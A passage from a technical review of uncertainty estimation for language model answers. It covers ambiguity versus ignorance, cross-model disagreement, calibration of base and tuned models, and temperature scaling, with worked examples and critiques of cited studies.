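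A marker who follows AmbigQA accepts either answer, but "dyslexia" wouldn't help a person who wanted the name of a word puzzle. More training data can't show which reading the person meant, though a system could ask. This may be one reason to agree with Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), who in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* consider the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too limited for systems that talk with a user.

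Disagreement among samples rises with both ambiguity and ignorance, so it can't measure either one alone. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores based on consistency are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only when the question itself contributes no uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, these scores were close to random on ambiguous questions.

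Yang and colleagues (2025), also cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, got a more favourable result: entropy and consistency still worked well on questions with several answers, although verbalized confidence became much less useful. The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. A score can measure ignorance poorly and still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. On MACE, for instance, agreement still ranked answers fairly well when the questions had different numbers of correct answers.

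### Putting an answer in the prompt

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate uncertainty due to ignorance by asking the model the same question again with its earlier answer in the prompt. They assume that the earlier answer will sway a model that is guessing, but not one that knows several correct answers.

Their score compares the probability of each pair of answers with what it would be if the second answer did not depend on the first. For a first answer $y_1$ and a second answer $y_2$, this is the mutual information

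$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{y_1,\,y_2} p(y_1, y_2)\,\log\frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

Suppose a model answers "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?" with "insulin" half the time and "glucagon" the other half, and still chooses evenly when we put its first answer in the prompt and ask again. Each of the four possible pairs of answers then has probability 0.25, which is $0.5 \times 0.5$, so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero.

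Now suppose the model also divides its answers evenly on "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", but only because it is guessing. When we ask again, it repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time. The two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each, so the score is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats for both questions, so the second round of answers has added information that the first round did not contain.

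The method fails if a model that has learned both hormones responds to "insulin" in the prompt by naming the other one. If it switched 90% of the time, the score would again be 0.37, because mutual information measures dependence whether the model repeats the prompted answer or switches from it. The method also misses repeated errors, because a model that always answers "glucagon" scores zero even when that answer is wrong.

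The published gains are also narrow. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the gains come mainly from questions with several answers and are small on ordinary questions with one answer.

Grünefeld and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without sampling. If $p$ is the probability of an answer and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, their estimates for a one-token answer are

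$$u_{\text{question}} = p(1-p), \qquad u_{\text{ignorance}} = \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2$$

The second estimate is large when small changes to the parameters would change $p$ a lot, which suggests that training has not settled the answer. The first estimate depends only on $p$, so an answer with probability 0.5 gets 0.25 whether the question has two correct answers or the model has not learned which of two is correct. Despite its name, this estimate therefore can't show that the uncertainty lies in the question.

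On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the sum of the two had the best average AUROC of the methods compared, but it was only 0.63. On TriviaQA, the method was close to chance.

### How much does it help to know which questions are ambiguous?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether a predictor of model errors does better when its input includes which questions are ambiguous. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they graded one answer and sampled ten more to compute six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and the iterative-prompting score of Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues.

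Besides AmbigQA and TriviaQA, they used NCQA, a small set of yes/no questions on which the evidence conflicts. For example, both "yes" and "no" count as correct answers to "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

Their baseline is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from the uncertainty scores $x$. The extended version has two networks, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and combines them as

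$$\hat{c} = (1-a)\,E_u(x) + a\,E_a(x)$$

When true ambiguity labels are available, $a$ is 1 for an ambiguous question and 0 otherwise, so only one network is used. Without them, $a$ is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous.

They report the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. We discard answers one by one, starting with the most doubtful, and plot the accuracy of those that remain. If $A$ is the area under this curve, then

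$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 means discarding answers by score removes every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 means it does no better than discarding them at random.

| Qwen3-14B | Baseline | True ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
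| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| NCQA, semantic entropy | 0.086 | 0.968 | 0.533 |

*PRR for the version with two networks.*

Iterative prompting did worst on AmbigQA, where its PRR of 0.014 was barely better than random. Its score is designed to ignore ambiguity, so it should have had an advantage on this dataset.

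Adding true ambiguity labels to semantic entropy improves prediction slightly, by 0.050 on AmbigQA and 0.032 on TriviaQA. When the predictor already has all six scores, the labels add only 0.020 and 0.001. Predicted ambiguity usually helps more than the true labels do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute this to a probability being more informative than a yes-or-no label.

The iterative-prompting result on TriviaQA makes that explanation doubtful. True ambiguity labels lower the method's PRR slightly, from 0.204 to 0.196, while predicted ambiguity raises it to 0.568. If the true labels don't help, imperfect predictions of them shouldn't help this much. The features considered for the ambiguity model include other uncertainty scores and the language model's internal activations, so the predictions may carry information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity. The gains from true labels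 are therefore the better measure of what ambiguity itself contributes, and they are small outside NCQA.

On NCQA, a question's ambiguity label strongly predicts whether the answer is marked correct. The reported accuracies imply that 82 of the 100 test questions are ambiguous. Both possible answers to these count as correct, so all eight of Qwen3-14B's errors are on the other 18.

The labels for TriviaQA are less certain, because a language model produced them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions there at about 16%, but the accuracy figures they report for each model imply about 48%. Either far more questions were labelled ambiguous than intended, or the mix of questions differs from the one they describe. They also chose their network settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions on which they report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the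 results look better than they are.

Simply ignoring disagreement on ambiguous questions would be a mistake. Qwen3-14B was right on 49.7% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and 54.8% of the others, even though the ambiguous ones accept more answers. On MACE, by contrast, accuracy rises with the number of correct answers. Real ambiguous questions may often concern subjects that models have learned less about, in which case ambiguity and lack of knowledge occur together.

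Disagreement among sampled answers is a poor indicator of which questions are ambiguous. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, while a classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.73. The activations therefore contain some information about ambiguity that the sampled answers mostly lack.

Ambiguity is unlikely to be the main reason that a simple score based on the most probable string beats semantic entropy on AmbigQA (0.483 to 0.421). Staliūnaitė and colleagues take this result as support for the view that ambiguity harms scores based on meaning, but the simple score's lead is larger on TriviaQA, which they describe as mostly unambiguous (0.738 to 0.641).

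### Asking the model why it is uncertain

A model might still be able to distinguish a problem with the question from a gap in its own knowledge. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* with UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. For each question, the model must answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question has an answer that the model can't work out.

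The answerable questions are difficult. Some need facts that a person would normally look up, and others are olympiad mathematics problems. The unanswerable ones include mathematics problems with a necessary piece of information removed.

Ren and colleagues score each reply with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "Data Uncertain", recall is the share of unanswerable questions that get this label. Precision compares that share with the share of answerable questions, among those the model failed to answer correctly, that wrongly get the same label:

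$$P = \frac{r}{r + w}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2Pr}{P + r}$$

Here $r$ is the recall and $w$ is the share of wrong labels. A model that answered "Data Uncertain" to everything would have $r = w = 1$ and an F1 of 66.7%, so many of the reported scores are less impressive than they look.

| Model | Knowledge, "Data" | Knowledge, "Model" | Reasoning, "Data" | Reasoning, "Model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Data Uncertain" | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
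| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |

*F1 in percent. The first row is calculated from the formula. The thinking model writes out long reasoning before it answers.*

Ren and colleagues call performance reasonable on data uncertainty and much weaker on model uncertainty. On the knowledge questions, however, Qwen3-8B scores 69.8, only three points above always giving the same reply. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 do distinguish the two sources of uncertainty to a useful extent, especially on reasoning problems.

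Accuracy doesn't predict this ability. Gemini 3 Flash answered 32.3% of the answerable knowledge questions correctly, the highest share of the 18 models, but its F1 for "Model Uncertain" was 29.0. On reasoning problems, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), yet it never correctly answered "Model Uncertain". Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches models to expect a solution, so when they fail to find one, they attribute the failure to the question.

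Reinforcement learning on rewritten mathematics problems improved two small Qwen3 models. The training gave a higher reward for admitting the right kind of uncertainty than for a wrong answer. The improvement carried over to knowledge questions, which suggests that models can learn to distinguish kinds of uncertainty in a fairly general way.

UA-Bench doesn't test the hormone case directly. "Which hormone raises blood sugar?" is a clear question, and any of its correct answers is acceptable, so a model has no reason to reply "Data Uncertain". The benchmark covers questions that a system should return to the user, but agreement also fails on answerable questions like this one.

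### Repeated errors

A model may repeat an error because its training data contains a common misconception or because one wrong answer dominates its output. Simhi and colleagues (2025) describe models that give wrong answers with certainty even when they are capable of giving the right ones.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that such errors expose a fundamental mistake in the field. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without being told what the groups should be. They can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but not whether the groups correspond to anything real. The paper argues that semantic entropy has the same limitation.

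The argument also covers methods that never form explicit groups. For example, scores based on the eigenvalues of a similarity network come close to counting clusters. This part of the argument follows from the mathematics.

Their case for including P(True) is weaker. They plot a model's internal activations while it judges answers, and those for high and low P(True) form separate regions. Any classifier with two outputs could produce such a plot, including one trained on correct labels, so the plot doesn't show that P(True) measures consistency.

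Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that the methods are not all measuring the same thing. They took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, then compared two methods by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.080 for semantic entropy and P(True), where two random selections would give about 0.053. They use this low overlap to argue that uncertainty scores are unreliable, but it is equally a reason to doubt that P(True) shares all the weaknesses of agreement.

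Hoche, Franchi and other colleagues make a narrower claim in the title of their 2026 position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. Hoche and Franchi also helped develop the trained encoder for comparing answers. Hoche and colleagues cite the position paper for its warning against confusing disagreement with reliability, but their encoder has the same problem because it too measures only agreement.

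Agreement predicts correctness on average, and both position papers have to be reconciled with that. The best score that uses Hoche and colleagues' encoder has a mean AUROC of 0.76. If disagreement carried no information about reliability, the mean would be about 0.5.

A small calculation shows how an AUROC of 0.76 can coexist with many repeated errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and agreement is either high or low:

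| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 60 | 10 |
| Low agreement | 10 | 20 |

There are $70 \times 30 = 2100$ pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct one has higher agreement in $60 \times 20 = 1200$ pairs, and another 800 are ties, so AUROC is $(1200 + 400)/2100$, or 0.76. If a system accepts only the answers with high agreement, accuracy rises from 70% to 86%. But the accepted answers still include a third of the errors, and no stricter threshold can remove them.

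Whether this is good enough depends on the use. An improvement from 70% to 86% would be welcome in a trivia app, but in a clinic the remaining errors could be the most dangerous ones, because staff would have been told to trust those answers. Chen and colleagues make this argument in reply to the objection that consistency is a good enough proxy, and add that easy cases dominate an overall AUROC. Their description of current methods as "fundamentally blind to factual reality" is accurate for distinguishing between the two cells in the top row, but not for the table as a whole.

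They also answer a Bayesian objection that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes, so a confident error is a fault in the model and not in the score. They accept that measuring belief is useful for research, but argue that a score used as a safeguard has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers already judge scores this way whenever they report an AUROC against correctness.

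To expose repeated errors, Chen and colleagues propose setting the threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of correct answers are flagged, then counting how many errors the system still catches. In the example, it would catch none, because flagging the 20 incorrect answers with low agreement also flags 10 correct ones. This would be true even if there were no repeated errors. A low result can therefore come from repeated errors or from correct answers that vary, and the measure doesn't show which. Their other suggestion, computing AUROC only among answers with low uncertainty, tests repeated errors more directly.

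One way to catch repeated errors without another model is to use information that agreement discards. A score called semantic energy replaces cluster probabilities with a quantity computed from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Ten identical answers always have zero entropy, but their energy can still vary from question to question. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-14B, semantic energy had a higher PRR than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.754 against 0.641) but a lower one on AmbigQA (0.392 against 0.421). These figures cover all errors, so they don't show how many repeated errors semantic energy caught.

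### Do other models catch the error?

If one model always answers "glucagon", a different model may answer "insulin". Chen and colleagues recognise that their criticism does not apply to comparing different models, but they consider training and running several copies of a large model too expensive for most users. Hamidieh and colleagues avoid the training by using existing open models from different companies. They drew two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they still used ten answers in total.

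They measure the similarity $s$ of two answers on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Let $r$ and $r'$ be answers from the model under test and $q$ an answer from another model. Their scores are then

$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, r')], \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r, q)]$$

They call $U_{\text{self}}$ aleatoric uncertainty, the difference $U_{\text{cross}} - U_{\text{self}}$ epistemic uncertainty, and their sum, which equals $U_{\text{cross}}$, total uncertainty. These labels differ from the usual meaning of the terms. A model that guesses differently each time because it doesn't know the answer has a high $U_{\text{self}}$, but uncertainty from ignorance is usually called epistemic.

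Suppose the tested model always answers "glucagon" to "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?". Of four other models, two always answer "insulin", one "cortisol" and one "glucagon". If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.75. Comparing the models reveals a possible error that the tested model's own samples could not, because they all agree.

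Real answers show the same pattern. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled ten tasks and selected the 5% of answers on which models disagreed least with themselves. Among these, the difference between $U_{\text{cross}}$ and $U_{\text{self}}$ was significantly larger for incorrect answers than for correct ones. The difference separated correct from incorrect answers less well when a model's own samples varied more. Some earlier systems consult a second model only when the first seems unsure, so they skip the check where it was most useful in this study.

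Averaged over the five models, cross-model disagreement had a higher AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With Mistral-7B as the tested model, cross-model disagreement had a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the strongest other method. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

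The effect on accuracy is smaller. The next table shows what happens when a system declines to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty.

| Dataset | Accuracy, self-disagreement | Accuracy, cross-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| HotpotQA | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AmbigQA | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| CoQA | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.0% | 73.0% |

*Accuracy on the 80% of questions that the system answers, averaged over models.*

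On TriviaQA, cross-model disagreement removes about one more error per 100 questions than self-disagreement does, out of roughly 25 that would otherwise remain. On HotpotQA, it removes two to three more. Comparing answers across models catches some repeated errors, but most wrong answers remain.

Some of the benefit may come from consulting a more capable model. When Hamidieh and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with a single other model, the gain on TriviaQA was greater when that model was larger and more capable. But even a model less than half Mistral's size improved the AUROC, so greater capability can't be the whole explanation.

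Comparing different models' answers can also mislead when a question has several correct answers. If one model always answers "Which hormone raises blood sugar?" with "glucagon" and another always answers "cortisol", they disagree completely although both are right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic part of their score worked best on tasks where different models tended to be right on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks). It worked worst on tasks such as summarising news articles, which have many good answers.

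Models can also make the same error, especially if they learned from similar data. If all five models answer "glucagon" to "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", $U_{\text{cross}}$ is zero, just as it would be if they all gave the correct answer, "insulin". Shared errors may contribute to the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions common in human writing, though Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak gains there to varied correct answers.

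## Are frequencies of meanings calibrated? Base models, tuned models and temperature

Most experiments on agreement report AUROC, which can't show whether an agreement of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than 60 open models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Agreement was well calibrated for nearly all base models that answered directly, but often badly calibrated for models tuned to follow instructions. The paper also proposes a theory of why base and tuned models differ.

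### Sorting every possible answer into classes

The theory uses a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and an answer $s$ and returns a class. For "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", $B$ might put "insulin" and "It is insulin" in one class and "glucagon" in another. A class is like a meaning cluster, but it contains every wording the model could produce, not just those in a sample. As in semantic entropy, the probability of a class $k$, written $\pi(k \mid x)$, is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings.

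The confidence is the probability of the most probable class, $k^*$, and the model is right if the reference answer $y$ falls in that class. The model is calibrated over classes if, for every confidence $q$,

$$P\bigl(B(x,y) = k^* \,\bigm|\, \pi(k^* \mid x) = q\bigr) = q$$

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the confidence as the share of samples that fall in the largest class, which is the agreement of the majority answer.

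The definition also applies to functions that sort answers by something other than meaning, such as their first letter. A model can be calibrated for one function and not for another, and the theory is meant to predict which functions it will be calibrated for.

### Why training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Training a base model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in existing text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. This loss is defined on tokens rather than meanings, so calibration over meanings is a surprising result.

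A miscalibrated model has a higher loss than it needs to. Suppose a model's leading answer is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. We could multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The confidence would fall to 0.6, and the loss on these questions would fall by 0.023 nats on average. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over classes exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a multiplier that depends only on the confidence, can lower its loss.

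The argument then assumes that training should already have found any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn and would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem that supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved the assumption itself for language models. It is also more plausible for large errors in confidence than for small ones, because the possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error. Correcting a confidence of 0.70 to 0.68 would lower the loss by only about 0.001 nats.

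It remains to say when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. If $w$ is the multiplier for the leading class, the adjusted probability of the next token $t$ is

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\bigl[1 + (w-1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

where $g(t)$ is the probability that the finished answer will belong to the leading class if $t$ comes next. The table applies this to the example, treating each word as one token.

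| First word | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be insulin | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| It | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| glucagon | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The probability of "It" stays the same because the word gives no information about which hormone will follow. After "It is", the same formula lowers the probability of "insulin" from 0.7 to 0.6. The total for insulin is then $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.6 = 0.60$, as intended.

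To make this adjustment, the model must estimate its confidence before it writes the first word, because $w$ depends on that confidence. It must also estimate $g(t)$ as it writes. Both quantities concern the model's own answers, so estimating them doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, the adjustment takes only a small extra computation.

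They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated over meanings if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over those meanings. They present this as a conjecture, because only the link between calibration and loss is fully proved. The conjecture also applies only to questions similar to the training text. They give TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on common misconceptions, as an example of a dataset where a base model could well be miscalibrated.

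### Testing the theory on more than 60 models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). For each question, they gave the model five worked examples and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They tested over 650 combinations of model, dataset and style of answer, using up to 10,000 questions from each dataset.

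The worked examples showed the model whether to reply with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. A separate model, Qwen3-14B, extracted the short answer from full sentences and, on the factual questions, also judged which answers were equivalent. The paper measures calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that behaves much like ECE with bins 0.05 wide. It plots the errors but has no table of them, so the next table gives only their usual direction.

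| Model | Short phrase or sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated, with few exceptions | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not depend noticeably on size or accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, so the agreement among a model's answers can match its accuracy even when it gets most questions wrong. Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short phrases, although the wording of sentences varies much more.

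This result limits how often a base model repeats an error. If agreement is calibrated on a set of questions, the model is almost always right when all 50 samples agree. Ten replies of "glucagon" to a question about lowering blood sugar would then be rare on that set. But calibration is averaged over the whole set, so such errors could still be common on a particular topic in it.

### What tuning changes

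The theory applies to training that minimises cross-entropy. Much instruction tuning instead rewards the model for responses that people or another model prefer. The model earns the most reward by always giving the response with the highest expected reward, even if that response has only a 60% chance of being right. The reward itself does not penalise a model whose sampled answers agree more often than they are correct.

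A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B supports this explanation. The first is the base model, and the second has had supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy on example conversations. The third has also had direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

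There is therefore stronger evidence that preference training harms calibration than that instruction tuning in general does. In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, however, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures systematically break this calibration". In the earlier version of the abstract, they attribute the harm only to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which fits the Mistral comparison better. That comparison covers a single family of models, though, and the theory does not predict that preference training always harms calibration.

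### Why step-by-step reasoning changes the result

When a base model reasons step by step, it usually can't predict its final answer from the question alone, because it arrives at the answer by working through the problem. Reasoning is useful for this reason, but the theory implies calibration only when the model can predict its answer from the question.

The resulting error is underconfidence. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its wrong answers vary widely. The correct answer will almost always be the most common one in 50 samples, but only about 60% of the samples will agree on it. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often led by only a small margin. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause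 the underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether a model could predict its own answers. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and added a small set of trainable parameters, called a LoRA adapter, to each. They trained the adapter to produce the model's final answers straight from the question, skipping any reasoning. The adapter's average loss can't fall below the semantic entropy of the model's answers, so the excess over that entropy measures how hard the answers are to predict:

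$$\text{excess} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_{\text{adapter}}(B(x,s) \mid x)\bigr] - \mathrm{SE}(x)$$

They did this on GSM8K for all three styles of answer, which gave 15 combinations. The combinations with a small excess also had a small calibration error. Those with a large excess were the step-by-step answers and the full-sentence answers of the smallest model. This agrees with the theory, and the test needs no reference answers, so in principle it could predict miscalibration before anyone grades the model. But most of the contrast is between reasoning and direct answers, which also differ in other ways, such as length. The study did not test reasoning on trivia, where it may change the answer less.

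### Temperature changes agreement by itself

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At another temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The share of the leading answer becomes

$$\frac{0.8^{1/T}}{0.8^{1/T} + 0.2^{1/T}}$$

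| Temperature | Expected agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The model, the question and the chance that the leading answer is correct are the same in every row. If that chance is 80%, agreement is calibrated at temperature 1 and 14 percentage points too high at 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.5 for their 2023 experiments based on AUROC rather than calibration.

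When answers have several wordings, temperature can also change which meaning is most probable. Suppose each wording is a single token, and "glucagon" has one wording with probability 0.4 while "insulin" has three with probability 0.2 each. At temperature 1, insulin leads by 0.6 to 0.4. At temperature 0.5 we square the probabilities, and glucagon leads with a weight of 0.16 to insulin's $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$. Changing the temperature can therefore alter both accuracy and AUROC.

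### Fitting one temperature

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) fitted the temperature to data instead of fixing it in advance. The experiments used three tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. In SQuAD, the answer appears in a supplied passage.

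The fit works on tokens and needs neither sampling nor clustering. For each question in a calibration set, it feeds the reference answer $y$ to the model and looks for the temperature that makes its tokens most probable:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_i \log p_T(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Bigr]$$

This loss is large when a model often gives high probability to a wrong token, and a higher temperature reduces it. Lamb and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes the probabilities towards uniform wherever the model's top token is wrong. They fitted each temperature on about 60,000 questions and chose between settings by the Brier score on 2,000 others. Then they sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 test questions, clustered them with an entailment model and graded the leading cluster.

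They tested seven ways of turning clusters into confidence. The table below shows the simplest, the share of samples in the leading cluster. Calibration error is calculated like ECE, but with the same number of answers in every bin.

| Dataset and model | Fitted temperature | Error, fixed (labelled 1.0) | Error, fixed (labelled 0.5) | Error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
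| TriviaQA, Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

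The labels of the two fixed temperature settings are probably swapped. Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more, so a temperature of 0.5 should worsen an overconfident model's calibration, yet the calibration errors labelled 0.5 are much smaller on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For five of the other confidence measures, the temperature fitted for Mistral on TriviaQA was exactly 1.00, and for four of those five, the calibration errors are within 0.001 of those labelled 0.5.

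Under either labeling, the fitted temperature does better than both fixed temperatures on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, except for Mistral on TriviaQA, where there is a near tie. For Qwen, Lamb and colleagues also report ordinary ECE, which falls from 0.165 at the better fixed temperature to 0.080 at the fitted one on TriviaQA, and from 0.319 to 0.155 on Natural Questions.

Every fitted temperature in the table is above 1, which is consistent with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in tuned models at temperature 1. If tuning had turned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06, a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the overconfidence in place, and 0.5 adds to it. The fitted temperatures range from 1.09 to 2.41, so no single value suits every case. We expect a fitted value near 1 for a base model on familiar kinds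 of questions, but Lamb and colleagues did not test base models.

On SQuAD, fitting the temperature made calibration slightly worse. The models answered about 95% of these questions correctly, and their sampled answers already agreed at close to that rate, so the extra randomness made them underconfident. A temperature that improves token prediction doesn't always improve calibration over meanings.

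### AUROC and more flexible corrections

Fitting the temperature improved AUROC less consistently. Compared with the better fixed setting, the AUROC of agreement on TriviaQA rose from 0.832 to 0.852 for Llama and from 0.832 to 0.855 for Qwen, but only from 0.842 to 0.843 for Mistral. On Natural Questions, it fell from 0.748 to 0.728 for Mistral. Lamb and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is too strong for this measure.

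Some of these changes could come from grading different answers, since temperature affects which cluster ranks first. A comparison for Qwen avoids this by always grading the greedy answer, which doesn't depend on temperature. The AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.833 to 0.849 on TriviaQA, from 0.749 to 0.758 on Natural Questions and from 0.653 to 0.707 on SQuAD. The SQuAD gain is the largest but is based on only about 110 wrong answers.

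Low temperatures may reduce AUROC by producing ties. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, all ten samples agree more than half the time at temperature 0.5. Many questions then get an agreement of 1.0, so agreement can't rank them against each other.

Lamb and colleagues also tried corrections with many more parameters. One learns a separate temperature for every token position, and another, Platt scaling, learns a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Their calibration errors on Natural Questions with Llama were 0.149 and 0.168, compared with 0.057 for a single temperature. They argue that the first method can lower its loss by fitting common words and punctuation, which have little to do with the answer's meaning. They report that its training loss was often almost zero, yet it still calibrated meanings less well.

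Their grading may make all these results look better than they should. They drew up to four answers from the leading cluster and counted the cluster as correct if any of them matched the reference. This makes it less likely that a correct answer is rejected for its wording, but it also gives a wrong answer up to four chances to share enough words with the reference to pass.

### When several meanings are correct

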